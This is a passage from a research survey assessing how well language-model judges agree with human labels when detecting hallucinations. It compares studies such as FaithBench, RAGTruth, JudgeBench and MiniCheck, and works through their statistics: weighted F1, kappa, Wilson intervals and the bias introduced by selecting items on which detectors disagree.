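The test items came from two collections. Begin contains chatbot responses that were supposed to draw on a given piece of text, taken from three dialogue datasets, and human annotators had marked each response as faithful or unfaithful. From HaluEval, Kulkarni and colleagues took dialogue responses and answers to questions. They scored the judge by weighted F1. This is the F1 score for the hallucinated items averaged with the F1 score for the sound ones, where each counts in proportion to its share $p$ or $1-p$ of the items:

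$$F_{\text{weighted}} = p \, F_{\text{hallucinated}} + (1-p) \, F_{\text{sound}}$$

GPT-4o mini averaged 0.74 and Critic 0.67, while random labels would score between 0.50 and 0.56. Random labels are a weak baseline, though, when most items are hallucinated. A metric that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hallucinated items, $p$. Its weighted F1 is therefore $2p^2/(1+p)$, which is 0.74 when $p$ is 82%. The last column of the table gives this score for each subset.

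| Subset | Share hallucinated | GPT-4o mini | Critic | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 83% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 82% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 61% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50% | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

On TopicalChat, the judge had a slightly lower weighted F1 than a metric that flags every response, because it missed many hallucinations in a set that consisted mostly of them. The published totals imply that it caught about 62% of the hallucinated responses and passed about 91% of the sound ones. Its labels therefore still had some use, with a balanced accuracy of about 76%, compared with 50% for flagging everything.

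Critic beat the judge on TopicalChat and Wizard of Wikipedia. It had an advantage on Wizard of Wikipedia because it was introduced with FaithDial, a dataset made by correcting Wizard of Wikipedia responses. On HaluEval, Critic did no better than chance.

The HaluEval labels do not record human judgments of the answers. An item counts as hallucinated if ChatGPT wrote it to be false and as sound if it came from the original dataset. Only the three Begin subsets have human labels, and on those Critic averaged 0.78 and GPT-4o mini 0.77. The judge's lead over the classifier therefore comes entirely from the subsets without human labels. Still, the judge has the advantage of working tolerably on all five subsets without any training for them.

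On the HaluEval questions, Q² scored 0.87 and the comparison of meanings 0.76, both well above the judge's 0.66. The judge may have scored lower partly because Kulkarni and colleagues took its prompts from HaluEval, whose standard prompt leaves the judge to rely on its own knowledge, while Q² could consult the source text. They also gave each of the other two metrics the cutoff that maximized its score on the same data, which inflates that score. Half the items in each HaluEval set were hallucinated, but the judge flagged 66% of the dialogue responses and only 37% of the answers to questions, so it flagged too many in one set and too few in the other.

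Other researchers have also found that a trained classifier can match a general-purpose judge at checking text against a source. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model, with 770 million parameters, that matched GPT-4's accuracy on a combined set of fact-checking benchmarks at 1/400 of the cost. However, GPT-4 had produced the model's training examples, so the model wasn't independent of it.

### Scores for news summaries

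The most negative result comes from Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023). In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, they had the June 2023 version of the original GPT-4 rate the faithfulness of news summaries from 1 to 5. They measured how closely its scores followed the 2,250 human judgments in FRANK, which cover nine systems' summaries of articles from two news datasets.

They reported partial correlations, which remove the influence of a third variable. This matters because FRANK mixes systems and datasets of different quality. If one dataset has far more errors than the other, a judge that merely recognizes which dataset a summary came from will appear to agree with people. With one such variable $z$, the partial correlation between the judge's scores $x$ and the human scores $y$ is

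$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ have an ordinary correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with $z$, their partial correlation controlling for $z$ is about 0.22.

GPT-4's overall partial correlation with the human scores was 0.09 by Pearson's measure of linear correlation and 0.06 by Spearman's, which uses only the order of the scores. Fu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 showed no significant correlation, meaning none above 0.3. In a sample of this size, 0.09 is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the human scores. For individual types of error, GPT-4's Pearson correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.05.

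A second method did no better. GPT-4 wrote a question and answer based on the summary, then answered the same question from the article, and a script compared the two answers. The overall correlation was −0.001. One question per summary can only expose an error in what it asks about, so this result is weak evidence about what GPT-4 could detect. The workshop version of Fu and colleagues' paper adds Claude 2 and reaches the same conclusion.

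The direct ratings are harder to dismiss, since Fu and colleagues had tried several prompts and kept the best. But the prompt asked for a number without an explanation, did not define a score of 2 or 4, and gave one example, which scored 5. Some other results are also odd. GPT-3.5 had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 for errors about circumstances and −0.27 for errors about what a pronoun refers to, while its Pearson correlations for both were close to zero. I find it hard to think of an ability that would produce this pattern, and I would guess that the scores were distributed unusually.

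Later judges did better on a different collection of summaries. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations with human consistency scores on SummEval of 0.55 for GPT-4o mini, 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are ordinary correlations, the kind that Fu and colleagues distrusted, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.61 reflects changes in model, dataset and statistic. Measuring how much each contributed would require running the same judge on both datasets and calculating both statistics.

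### Short answers with a reference

Judges agree with people far more often when they compare a short answer with a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose an easy task of this kind so that disagreements could be attributed to the judges rather than the questions. Nine models answered 400 pub-quiz questions from TriviaQA, and thirteen judges marked the answers correct or incorrect.

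Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa. Unlike kappa, it assumes that both labellers flag at the same rate, the average of their two rates, so it lowers a judge's score more for flagging too much or too little. When the two rates are close, the measures give almost identical results.

GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with human labels, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.87. Two Llama models with public weights had 0.88, and individual people had 0.96 when compared with the human majority. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the nine models differed from the human scores by 0.75 to 4.25 percentage points, and seven of the nine were lower than the human scores.

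GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were concentrated in incomplete answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 answers from one model by type. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones, such as "December" where the reference had "December 20". The human guidelines counted incomplete answers as incorrect, but by the definition of factual correctness, "December" is not a hallucination because it asserts nothing false. Someone counting hallucinations therefore has more reason to trust GPT-4 Turbo on these quiz questions than the overall agreement suggests.

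Kogilathota and colleagues made a similar check on GPT-4 for their study of questions about images. Three experts independently labelled 200 answers, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. The task was well suited to a judge because GPT-4 had the reference answer and about two thirds of the questions in the full dataset called for a yes or a no.

A sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty. If $\hat p$ is the observed agreement, $n$ the number of items and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

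$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 194 agreements out of 200, the interval runs from about 94% to 99%.

The more serious uncertainty is whether GPT-4's errors were missed hallucinations or false positives. GPT-4 labeled about 11% of the answers in the full dataset as hallucinated. At that rate, the sample would contain about 22 hallucinations, and a judge that passed every answer would agree with people 89% of the time. Agreement of 97% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.85. GPT-4's sensitivity would be 73% (16 out of 22) if all six disagreements were hallucinations it missed, and 100% if all six were false positives. Kogilathota and colleagues do not say which they were, but they used lenient criteria to keep false positives down, which makes misses more likely.

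The sample of 200 answers is also spread over eight models and many kinds of question, so it is too small to check GPT-4's labels on any one kind. GPT-4 labelled 47% of the answers about time and video as hallucinated, far more than in any other domain, and the probes predicted its labels on these answers no better than chance. Either the probes failed on these questions or GPT-4's labels were unreliable, and the sample is too small to show which.

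### Newer judges and finer labels

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, checked one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two versions of a similar task. They asked models factual questions about invented people, companies and stars, such as who runs a company that does not exist. The right response was to decline, so any specific answer counted as a hallucination. Gemini's labels matched a person's on all 200 answers in a random sample, which puts the true agreement rate above about 98%. The judge only had to recognize whether the model had given an answer, which required no knowledge of the world.

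The other version used real people and things, and the judge compared each answer with a reference and labeled it correct, hallucinated or refused. Agreement fell to 83.3% on 120 answers (95% interval about 76% to 89%), with a kappa of 0.75. Lu and colleagues deliberately included questions with ambiguous or changing answers, such as a person's occupation. For these questions, an answer that differs from the reference may still be true, and a judge and a person can reasonably disagree about whether it matches.

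In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found a similar drop within a single set of answers. They gave programming models impossible requests, such as using a software package that was never published, along with similar requests that were possible. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was given a note explaining why each impossible request could not be met. It labelled each response as a hallucination, a refusal or correct.

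| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| People: refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| People: correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The labels agree on 130 of 138 responses (94%), with a kappa of 0.91. The judge's sensitivity is 93%, and its specificity is 95% when refusals are counted as sound.

For each hallucination, the judge also chose one of four types of behavior: confident invention, a warning followed by invention anyway, a quiet switch to a different task, or output too broken to use. The judge and the human labels agreed on the type for only 67% of the 42 responses that both counted as hallucinations. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 52% to 79%, and Dasu and colleagues describe their results on behavior as indicative only. Even a judge that reliably detects hallucinations can be much less reliable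 at classifying them.

The 94% agreement was calculated after a review that could raise it but not lower it. The human labels were blind at first, but Dasu and colleagues then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed, and settled on a final label. They did not re-examine the responses on which both had agreed. If the first labels had matched the judge's on 122 responses (88%), for example, and Dasu and colleagues had then adopted the judge's label for half of the 16 disagreements, agreement would have risen to the same 94%. The review may well have made the labels more accurate, but the figure no longer measures how often the judge and an independent person reach the same verdict.

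Agreement is sometimes low because the judge and the person follow different rules. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a person checked 521 fields from machine-written reference lists and agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. Many of the disagreements were about the type of publication or the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. The judge treated a preprint's DOI as a mismatch with the published article's DOI, while the person accepted them as versions of the same work. Without these two fields, kappa rose to 0.84. A clearer instruction might have removed much of the disagreement without any change to the judge.

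### Human agreement as a yardstick

The most informative checks report how often people agree with each other as well as how often they agree with the judge, because the first figure gives a standard for the second, as in the MT-Bench study. In *ClinHallu* (2026), two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of a set of answers to medical questions. On whether an answer was correct, they agreed with each other 96.2% of the time and with the judge 94.0% of the time. On three labels that locate hallucinations at different stages of a model's reasoning, they agreed with each other on 91.0% to 93.2% of items and with the judge on 89.7% to 91.7%. The two evaluators therefore disagreed with each other more than half as often as they disagreed with the judge.

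*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a cited document supported the sentence that cited it. On 100 judgments, the model's average kappa with two people was 0.68, and the kappa between those two people was 0.71. A judge therefore had little room to do better on this task, even though 0.68 looks mediocre by itself.

Models other than GPT-4's successors also reach this level. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotations on each of 1,994 items. The average kappa between people was 0.80, and half of the judges, including several with public weights, fell within or above the human range. Researchers who need a judge that no company can withdraw could therefore consider one of these public models, though they would still have to check it on their own material.

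### Why the figures differ

The checks that report simple agreement can be put side by side, with a 95% interval for each.

| Study | Judge | Labels to choose from | Items | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | answered or refused | 200 | 100% | 98–100% |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | hallucinated or not | 200 | 97% | 94–99% |
| Dasu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | three outcomes | 138 | 94% | 89–97% |
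| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | three outcomes | 120 | 83% | 76–89% |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* | a language model | three labels per field | 521 | 80% | 77–84% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, TopicalChat | GPT-4o mini | hallucinated or not | 3,805 | 67% | 65–69% |
| Dasu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | four behaviors | 42 | 67% | 52–79% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each appear both near the top of the ranking and further down, so the ranking is of little use for deciding which judge is best. The judge's task mattered more than the choice of model. In the three highest rows, the judge could compare the response with a reference answer or an explanatory note, or needed no outside facts. On TopicalChat, it had to decide whether a passage supported everything in a conversational reply.

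Even when judges have reference answers, their agreement with people varies by dataset. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, where all judges had them, the best kappa was 0.93, on TriviaQA. Two judges had kappas of 0.74 and 0.78 on TruthfulQA, where the answers are longer and the false ones are popular misconceptions. Small changes to the items can affect agreement even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. Across 13 healthcare studies in the same review, agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

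The share of hallucinated items and the number of labels also affect raw agreement, because they change how often labels match by chance. But chance does not explain the whole drop in agreement with finer labels, since Lu and colleagues also found a kappa below 1, the value for perfect agreement, on their three-way task.

### What agreement can establish

High agreement on a good sample supports using the same judge and prompt on more items of the same kind. It is only weak evidence of how the judge will do on a different task, so the MT-Bench figure for preferences cannot replace any of the checks above.

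Agreement also can't show who is right when a judge and a person differ. If a person labels 90% of answers correctly and a judge labels all of them correctly, they will agree 90% of the time, and a researcher who treats the human labels as the truth will conclude that the judge is wrong about one answer in ten. By the formula used for the MT-Bench voters, two labellers who are each right 95% of the time, independently, agree on only 90.5% of items, including those that both get wrong. If the same plausible falsehoods fool people and judges, their errors are not independent, and they will agree more often than the formula predicts.

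The judge in the programming study was probably stricter than the people who labeled the responses. Dasu and colleagues write that most of the disagreements involved a real software package for which the model had invented a function. In their results table, the largest group of disagreements is five responses that the judge labeled as hallucinations and people labeled as correct. Their definition of hallucination includes invented functions, so the judge may have been right about some of these.

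How much agreement a researcher needs depends on the question. Thakur and colleagues tested a simple method that marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. Its Scott's pi was only 0.64, and it scored one model 21.5 points lower than people did. But because it was too strict with all nine models, it ranked them almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo. Such a method may be good enough for choosing the best of several models, but it would badly overstate how often any of them is wrong.

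## Tests on cases that are hard to label

Most of those comparisons used ordinary material, so a judge could score well by getting the easy items right. To test harder items, Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. They saw little point in having people label obvious hallucinations, which software already catches. On FaithBench, the original GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 53.45%, barely above chance.

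### Summaries on which detectors disagree

The summaries came from a public leaderboard that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing short passages. It is run by Vectara, a company that works on retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the passages contain details that are easy to confuse. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on the album.

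Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Two of the detectors were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo used as judges, and the other three were smaller models trained for the task. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. Each passage had one summary from each model, and Bao and colleagues kept 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries. They then removed passages with stray captions, advertisements or too much sports jargon, which left 66 passages and 660 summaries.

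Eleven people labelled the summaries, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. Two or three people read each summary, marked every suspicious stretch of text and gave it a label. They worked alone at first and then discussed their differences, which were often large. Text with nothing wrong was "consistent", and the rest was benign, questionable or unwanted, as in these examples:

| Label | The passage | The summary |
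|---|---|---|
| Benign | Tesla's Model S costs $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S |
| Questionable | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Unwanted | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |

To score the detectors, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had given to any part of it. They then counted questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated and the others as sound. By this strict rule, about two thirds of the summaries were hallucinated.

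All the detectors scored close to 50%. The best was GPT-4 Turbo, at 57.65%. Bao and colleagues also reported macro-F1, and the two scores together reveal what kind of mistakes the judges made. If $p$ is the share of hallucinated summaries, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{s+t}{2}$$

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{ps}{p(1+s)+(1-p)(1-t)} + \frac{(1-p)\,t}{(1-p)(1+t)+p(1-s)}$$

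Solving these equations with $p$ at about 0.67 gives the approximate values of $s$ and $t$ in the last two columns of the table.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Implied sensitivity | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.45% | 33.54% | 8% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 56.29% | 40.75% | 17% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.65% | 43.61% | 21% | 95% |

GPT-4 passed nearly every summary rather than guessing, and it caught about one hallucination in twelve. A version of MiniCheck, the small trained checker, had a similar balanced accuracy of 54.95%, but its macro-F1 of 54.90% implies that it erred in the opposite direction, flagging at least 70% of the hallucinated summaries and most of the sound ones.

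### The effect of selecting by disagreement

These scores do not measure the judges' accuracy on typical text, because GPT-4o helped to choose the items. If two detectors are each right about 90% of ordinary summaries and err independently, they will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them. Exactly one detector is right in each disagreement, so on a test made up only of those summaries, each will score about 50%. Two detectors that were right 99% of the time would also score about 50% on a test chosen this way.

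FaithBench's selection was looser than this. It used five detectors and, for each passage, could include up to three summaries on which they all agreed, but the effect is still visible in the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also helped to choose the items, had a balanced accuracy of 44.91%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The original GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo took no part in the selection, but they probably share many of GPT-4o's weaknesses. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for challenging samples.

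Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared FaithBench with three collections not selected in this way. They used news summaries from AggreFact written by older models trained only to summarize, summaries by six chatbots from RAGTruth, and summaries of city council meetings from TofuEval. They tried three prompts. The RAGAS prompt gives the judge a list of separate claims to verify, while the FACTS Grounding prompt and the one by Luo and colleagues present the whole summary. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent.

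| Judge or detector | Prompt | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RAGAS | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | FACTS Grounding | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | Luo | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini | FACTS Grounding | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini | Luo | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
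| MiniCheck, 7B version | none | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |

GPT-4o averaged between 76% and 82% on the three collections other than FaithBench, depending on the prompt. These figures are a fairer estimate of its accuracy on summaries than any FaithBench result, but they are well below the 97% agreement that Kogilathota and colleagues found for GPT-4 when it judged short answers against a reference.

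The prompt that worked best for GPT-4o on the other collections worked worst on FaithBench. The prompt may make judges too lenient on subtle errors. Selection could also explain the drop, since GPT-4o used that prompt when it helped to choose the items. But o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, shows the same drop and was not used in the selection.

GPT-4o's score on FaithBench was also higher than before, at 62.5% instead of 56.29% with much the same prompt. Tamber and colleagues had given each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, so one strict annotator could no longer decide the label. They also left out the benign and questionable summaries. Dropping items that people can't agree on is reasonable when testing a judge, but the remaining items were still difficult. GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 50.6% implies that it caught only about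 28% of the hallucinations, although these were now the clear ones.

### Showing the judge labelled summaries

Tamber and colleagues raised these scores considerably with a method called FaithJudge. The prompt contains other models' summaries of the same article, with human annotations showing which words were hallucinated, which part of the article they related to, and how serious the problem was. The judge then labels a new summary. Since FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, they could test the method by hiding the labels of one summary and showing the judge the other nine annotated summaries.

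GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose to 79.5%, and o3-mini's to 84.0%. Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights, reached 77.5%. A majority vote of several judges did no better than o3-mini alone. The table gives o3-mini's verdicts in full.

| Human label | o3-mini flags | o3-mini passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

Its sensitivity on clear hallucinations was 81%, and its specificity on consistent summaries was 87%. As Tamber and colleagues added examples to the prompt, results improved, mostly because the judge caught many more hallucinations, though specificity fell slightly.

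Some of this gain may come from recognizing repeated mistakes. If a passage leads several models into the same error, that error may already be marked in another summary the judge is given. This is legitimate if the aim is to rank models on a fixed set of articles, and FaithJudge does that well. It ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of FaithBench's ten models differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard. But the gain doesn't show that the judge has become better at finding hallucinations in general, and a new model that makes new kinds of mistakes might get less reliable labels.

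The method also needs a lot of human work before the judge can label anything. Tamber and colleagues used 750 summaries of 75 articles, with two or three people usually labelling each summary. Those labels can then help to judge any number of new models on the same 75 articles, but a new article needs its own set of labelled summaries. To extend FaithJudge to question answering and descriptions of businesses, Tamber and colleagues reused the human labels in RAGTruth. Someone checking a chatbot's answers about their own documents will rarely have similar labels.

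### Small trained checkers

If a project has human labels, it can also use them to train a small model. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest collections created for this purpose. It contains 17,790 responses from six models, which answered questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data and summarized news. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked every hallucinated stretch of text. Two people labelled each response, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The annotators found hallucinations in 43% of all responses and in 69% of the business descriptions.

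RAGTruth labels strictly for faithfulness, so a claim that the source doesn't support counts as a hallucination even if it may be true. An extra tag marks these possibly true claims for researchers who would rather exclude them.

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on part of this collection and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 78.7%, against 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt. The trained model had a large advantage because its training data came from the same annotators, tasks and six models as the test data. The result shows that labels from one's own task are valuable, but not that a small model would beat GPT-4 Turbo on other data.

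*MiniCheck* offers a better test of that, because its small model was not trained on examples from most of the datasets used to test it. To make one of the two kinds of training example, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each atomic fact in a claim, so that the two sentences support the fact only when combined. It then writes a document that includes all the sentences. Removing one sentence of a pair leaves the claim unsupported, which produces a hallucinated example almost identical to the sound one. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples of each kind and found that about one label in five was wrong, but the training still worked.

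MiniCheck's near-tie with GPT-4, mentioned earlier, was on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets with human labels, including AggreFact and TofuEval. MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, with GPT-4 ahead on six of the ten datasets. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It scored 87.8% on the steps of machine-written reasoning in Reveal, but only 59.2% on ExpertQA, whose questions were written by experts in many fields. MiniCheck scored 59.0% on ExpertQA, so the difficulty is not specific to GPT-4.

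When GPT-4 checked sentences against a document, splitting them into separate claims raised its average score by only 0.3 points and doubled the cost. Long answers may still need to be split to locate the error.

Researchers have reported similar results on individual datasets. *TofuEval* (2024) found that checkers not based on large language models could outperform most judges based on them on summaries of interviews and meetings. In the later tests by Tamber and colleagues, however, whether GPT-4o beat a small model, the 7B version of MiniCheck, depended on the prompt. GPT-4o was about four points ahead on average with its best prompt and slightly behind with its worst.

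### Mistakes in the human labels

Difficult items are also the ones people are most likely to mislabel. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for such mistakes in sets of this kind. Several models acted as fact-checkers, other models judged their reasoning, and the disputed items were reviewed. This produced one set with corrected labels and no ambiguous items, and another with only the ambiguous ones. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9.1% of the original items were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

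Si and colleagues tested judges on the cleaned set, which covers LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, a dataset of claims that require several steps of reasoning. They also trained FaithLens, an 8B checker that produces explanations with its verdicts. The costs are for about 1,200 items.

| Judge or checker | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 80.7% | not given |
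| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4% | $0.10 |

Newer judges do considerably better than GPT-4o, and small checkers have kept up with them. These scores might be a little too high for language models, because models helped find the items that needed correcting. A mistake that both models and people made was less likely to be found.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label news summaries from two older collections, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people then reviewed items where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 such items in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

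When both models agreed with each other and contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. When only one model contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with it less often, especially if it was GPT-5 Mini, which they supported in only 4 of 22 cases across the two collections.

Two of the study's authors did the review, and they could see each model's explanation and the words it flagged. A fluent argument for one side may have swayed them, so a fairer test would have hidden the source of each label and given reasons for both sides. Converting the SummEval labels may also have created some of the conflicts. Three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5, and a summary counted as sound only if all three gave it a 5. Even so, there were enough reversals that some of the errors counted against a judge on hard items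 may not be real.

### A current judge on RAGTruth

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's current models, on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. The model's balanced accuracy was 82.65%, which is within the range of GPT-4o's scores on the summaries in RAGTruth. The figures are not directly comparable because this test also included answers to questions and business descriptions.

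However, GPT-6 Sol flagged too many responses, whereas GPT-4 on FaithBench had passed nearly everything. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the hallucinated responses but flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Some of those flagged responses may contain real hallucinations that the annotators overlooked, as the reviewers in the study by Atasoy and colleagues often concluded about older labels. Nobody has checked this for GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on RAGTruth. The prompt, which asked for a verdict without an explanation, may also have contributed to the high rate of flagging.

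The study focused on decision models, which return a label and a probability but cannot write text. One of them, called pplx in the study, had a balanced accuracy of 82.66%, practically the same as GPT-6 Sol's, and cost 9 cents to run instead of $10.97. It missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses but wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the sound ones. People had found hallucinations in 35% of the responses. Based on the error rates, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 52% and pplx about 26%, so two judges with nearly equal balanced accuracy would give hallucination rates that differ by a factor of two.

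A judge's stated confidence was of limited use for finding its mistakes. Across all five kinds of hallucination in the study, GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Sending the items a decision model was least confident about to a second decision model worked better. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% at a few percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

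### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

The tests so far gave the judge a document to check against. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges that had no such document and had to rely on their own abilities. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style.

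GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.86% of the pairs with a simple prompt, and in 56.57% with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. It saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Under this scoring, a judge that guessed at random would get only 25% of the pairs right, and one that always chose the first answer would get none. This probably explains why some judges in the study scored far below 50%, including one at 13%. GPT-4o clearly had some ability to tell the answers apart, more than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe its results as barely better than random guessing, but it failed on almost half of the pairs.

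The pairs were also harder for GPT-4o than for other judges because they consisted of its own mistakes. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues made 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, no higher than on its own, so its poor result was not just an effect of judging its own answers.

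A more likely reason is that the judge could not solve the problems. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions without answers to compare, it solved 54.57% of them, close to its 56.57% accuracy as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also scored nearly the same on both tasks. A judge without a reference answer or a document is therefore least reliable on questions it would get wrong itself, which are often the ones other models hallucinate about.

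Models that reason at length did much better on JudgeBench, but the improvement was uneven. With the same prompt, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 80.86% overall. It judged all the programming pairs and 90% of the reasoning pairs correctly, but only 68% of the knowledge pairs, which are the closest to ordinary factual questions. Longer reasoning can expose a faulty argument or a bug, but it helps less when the judge lacks the relevant fact.

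## Experiments that change the question or the reference answer

When a judge and a person label an answer differently, the judge may have used another definition of hallucination or lacked the relevant facts, and the labels alone don't show which. Several groups have separated these causes by giving judges the same answers repeatedly and changing only the instructions or the reference answer.

### Two definitions, the same 900 answers

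Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of the definition of hallucination. They took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, answered every question. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up specific details that the reference answer did not settle, and found hallucinations in 401.

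Seven judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt required the judge to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support, and included the instruction "Do not use external knowledge". The factual-correctness prompt required the judge to flag only contradictions and false specific details, and broke the decision into a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels, first for the faithfulness prompt and then for the factual-correctness prompt.

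| Judge | Answers by Llama | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
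| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
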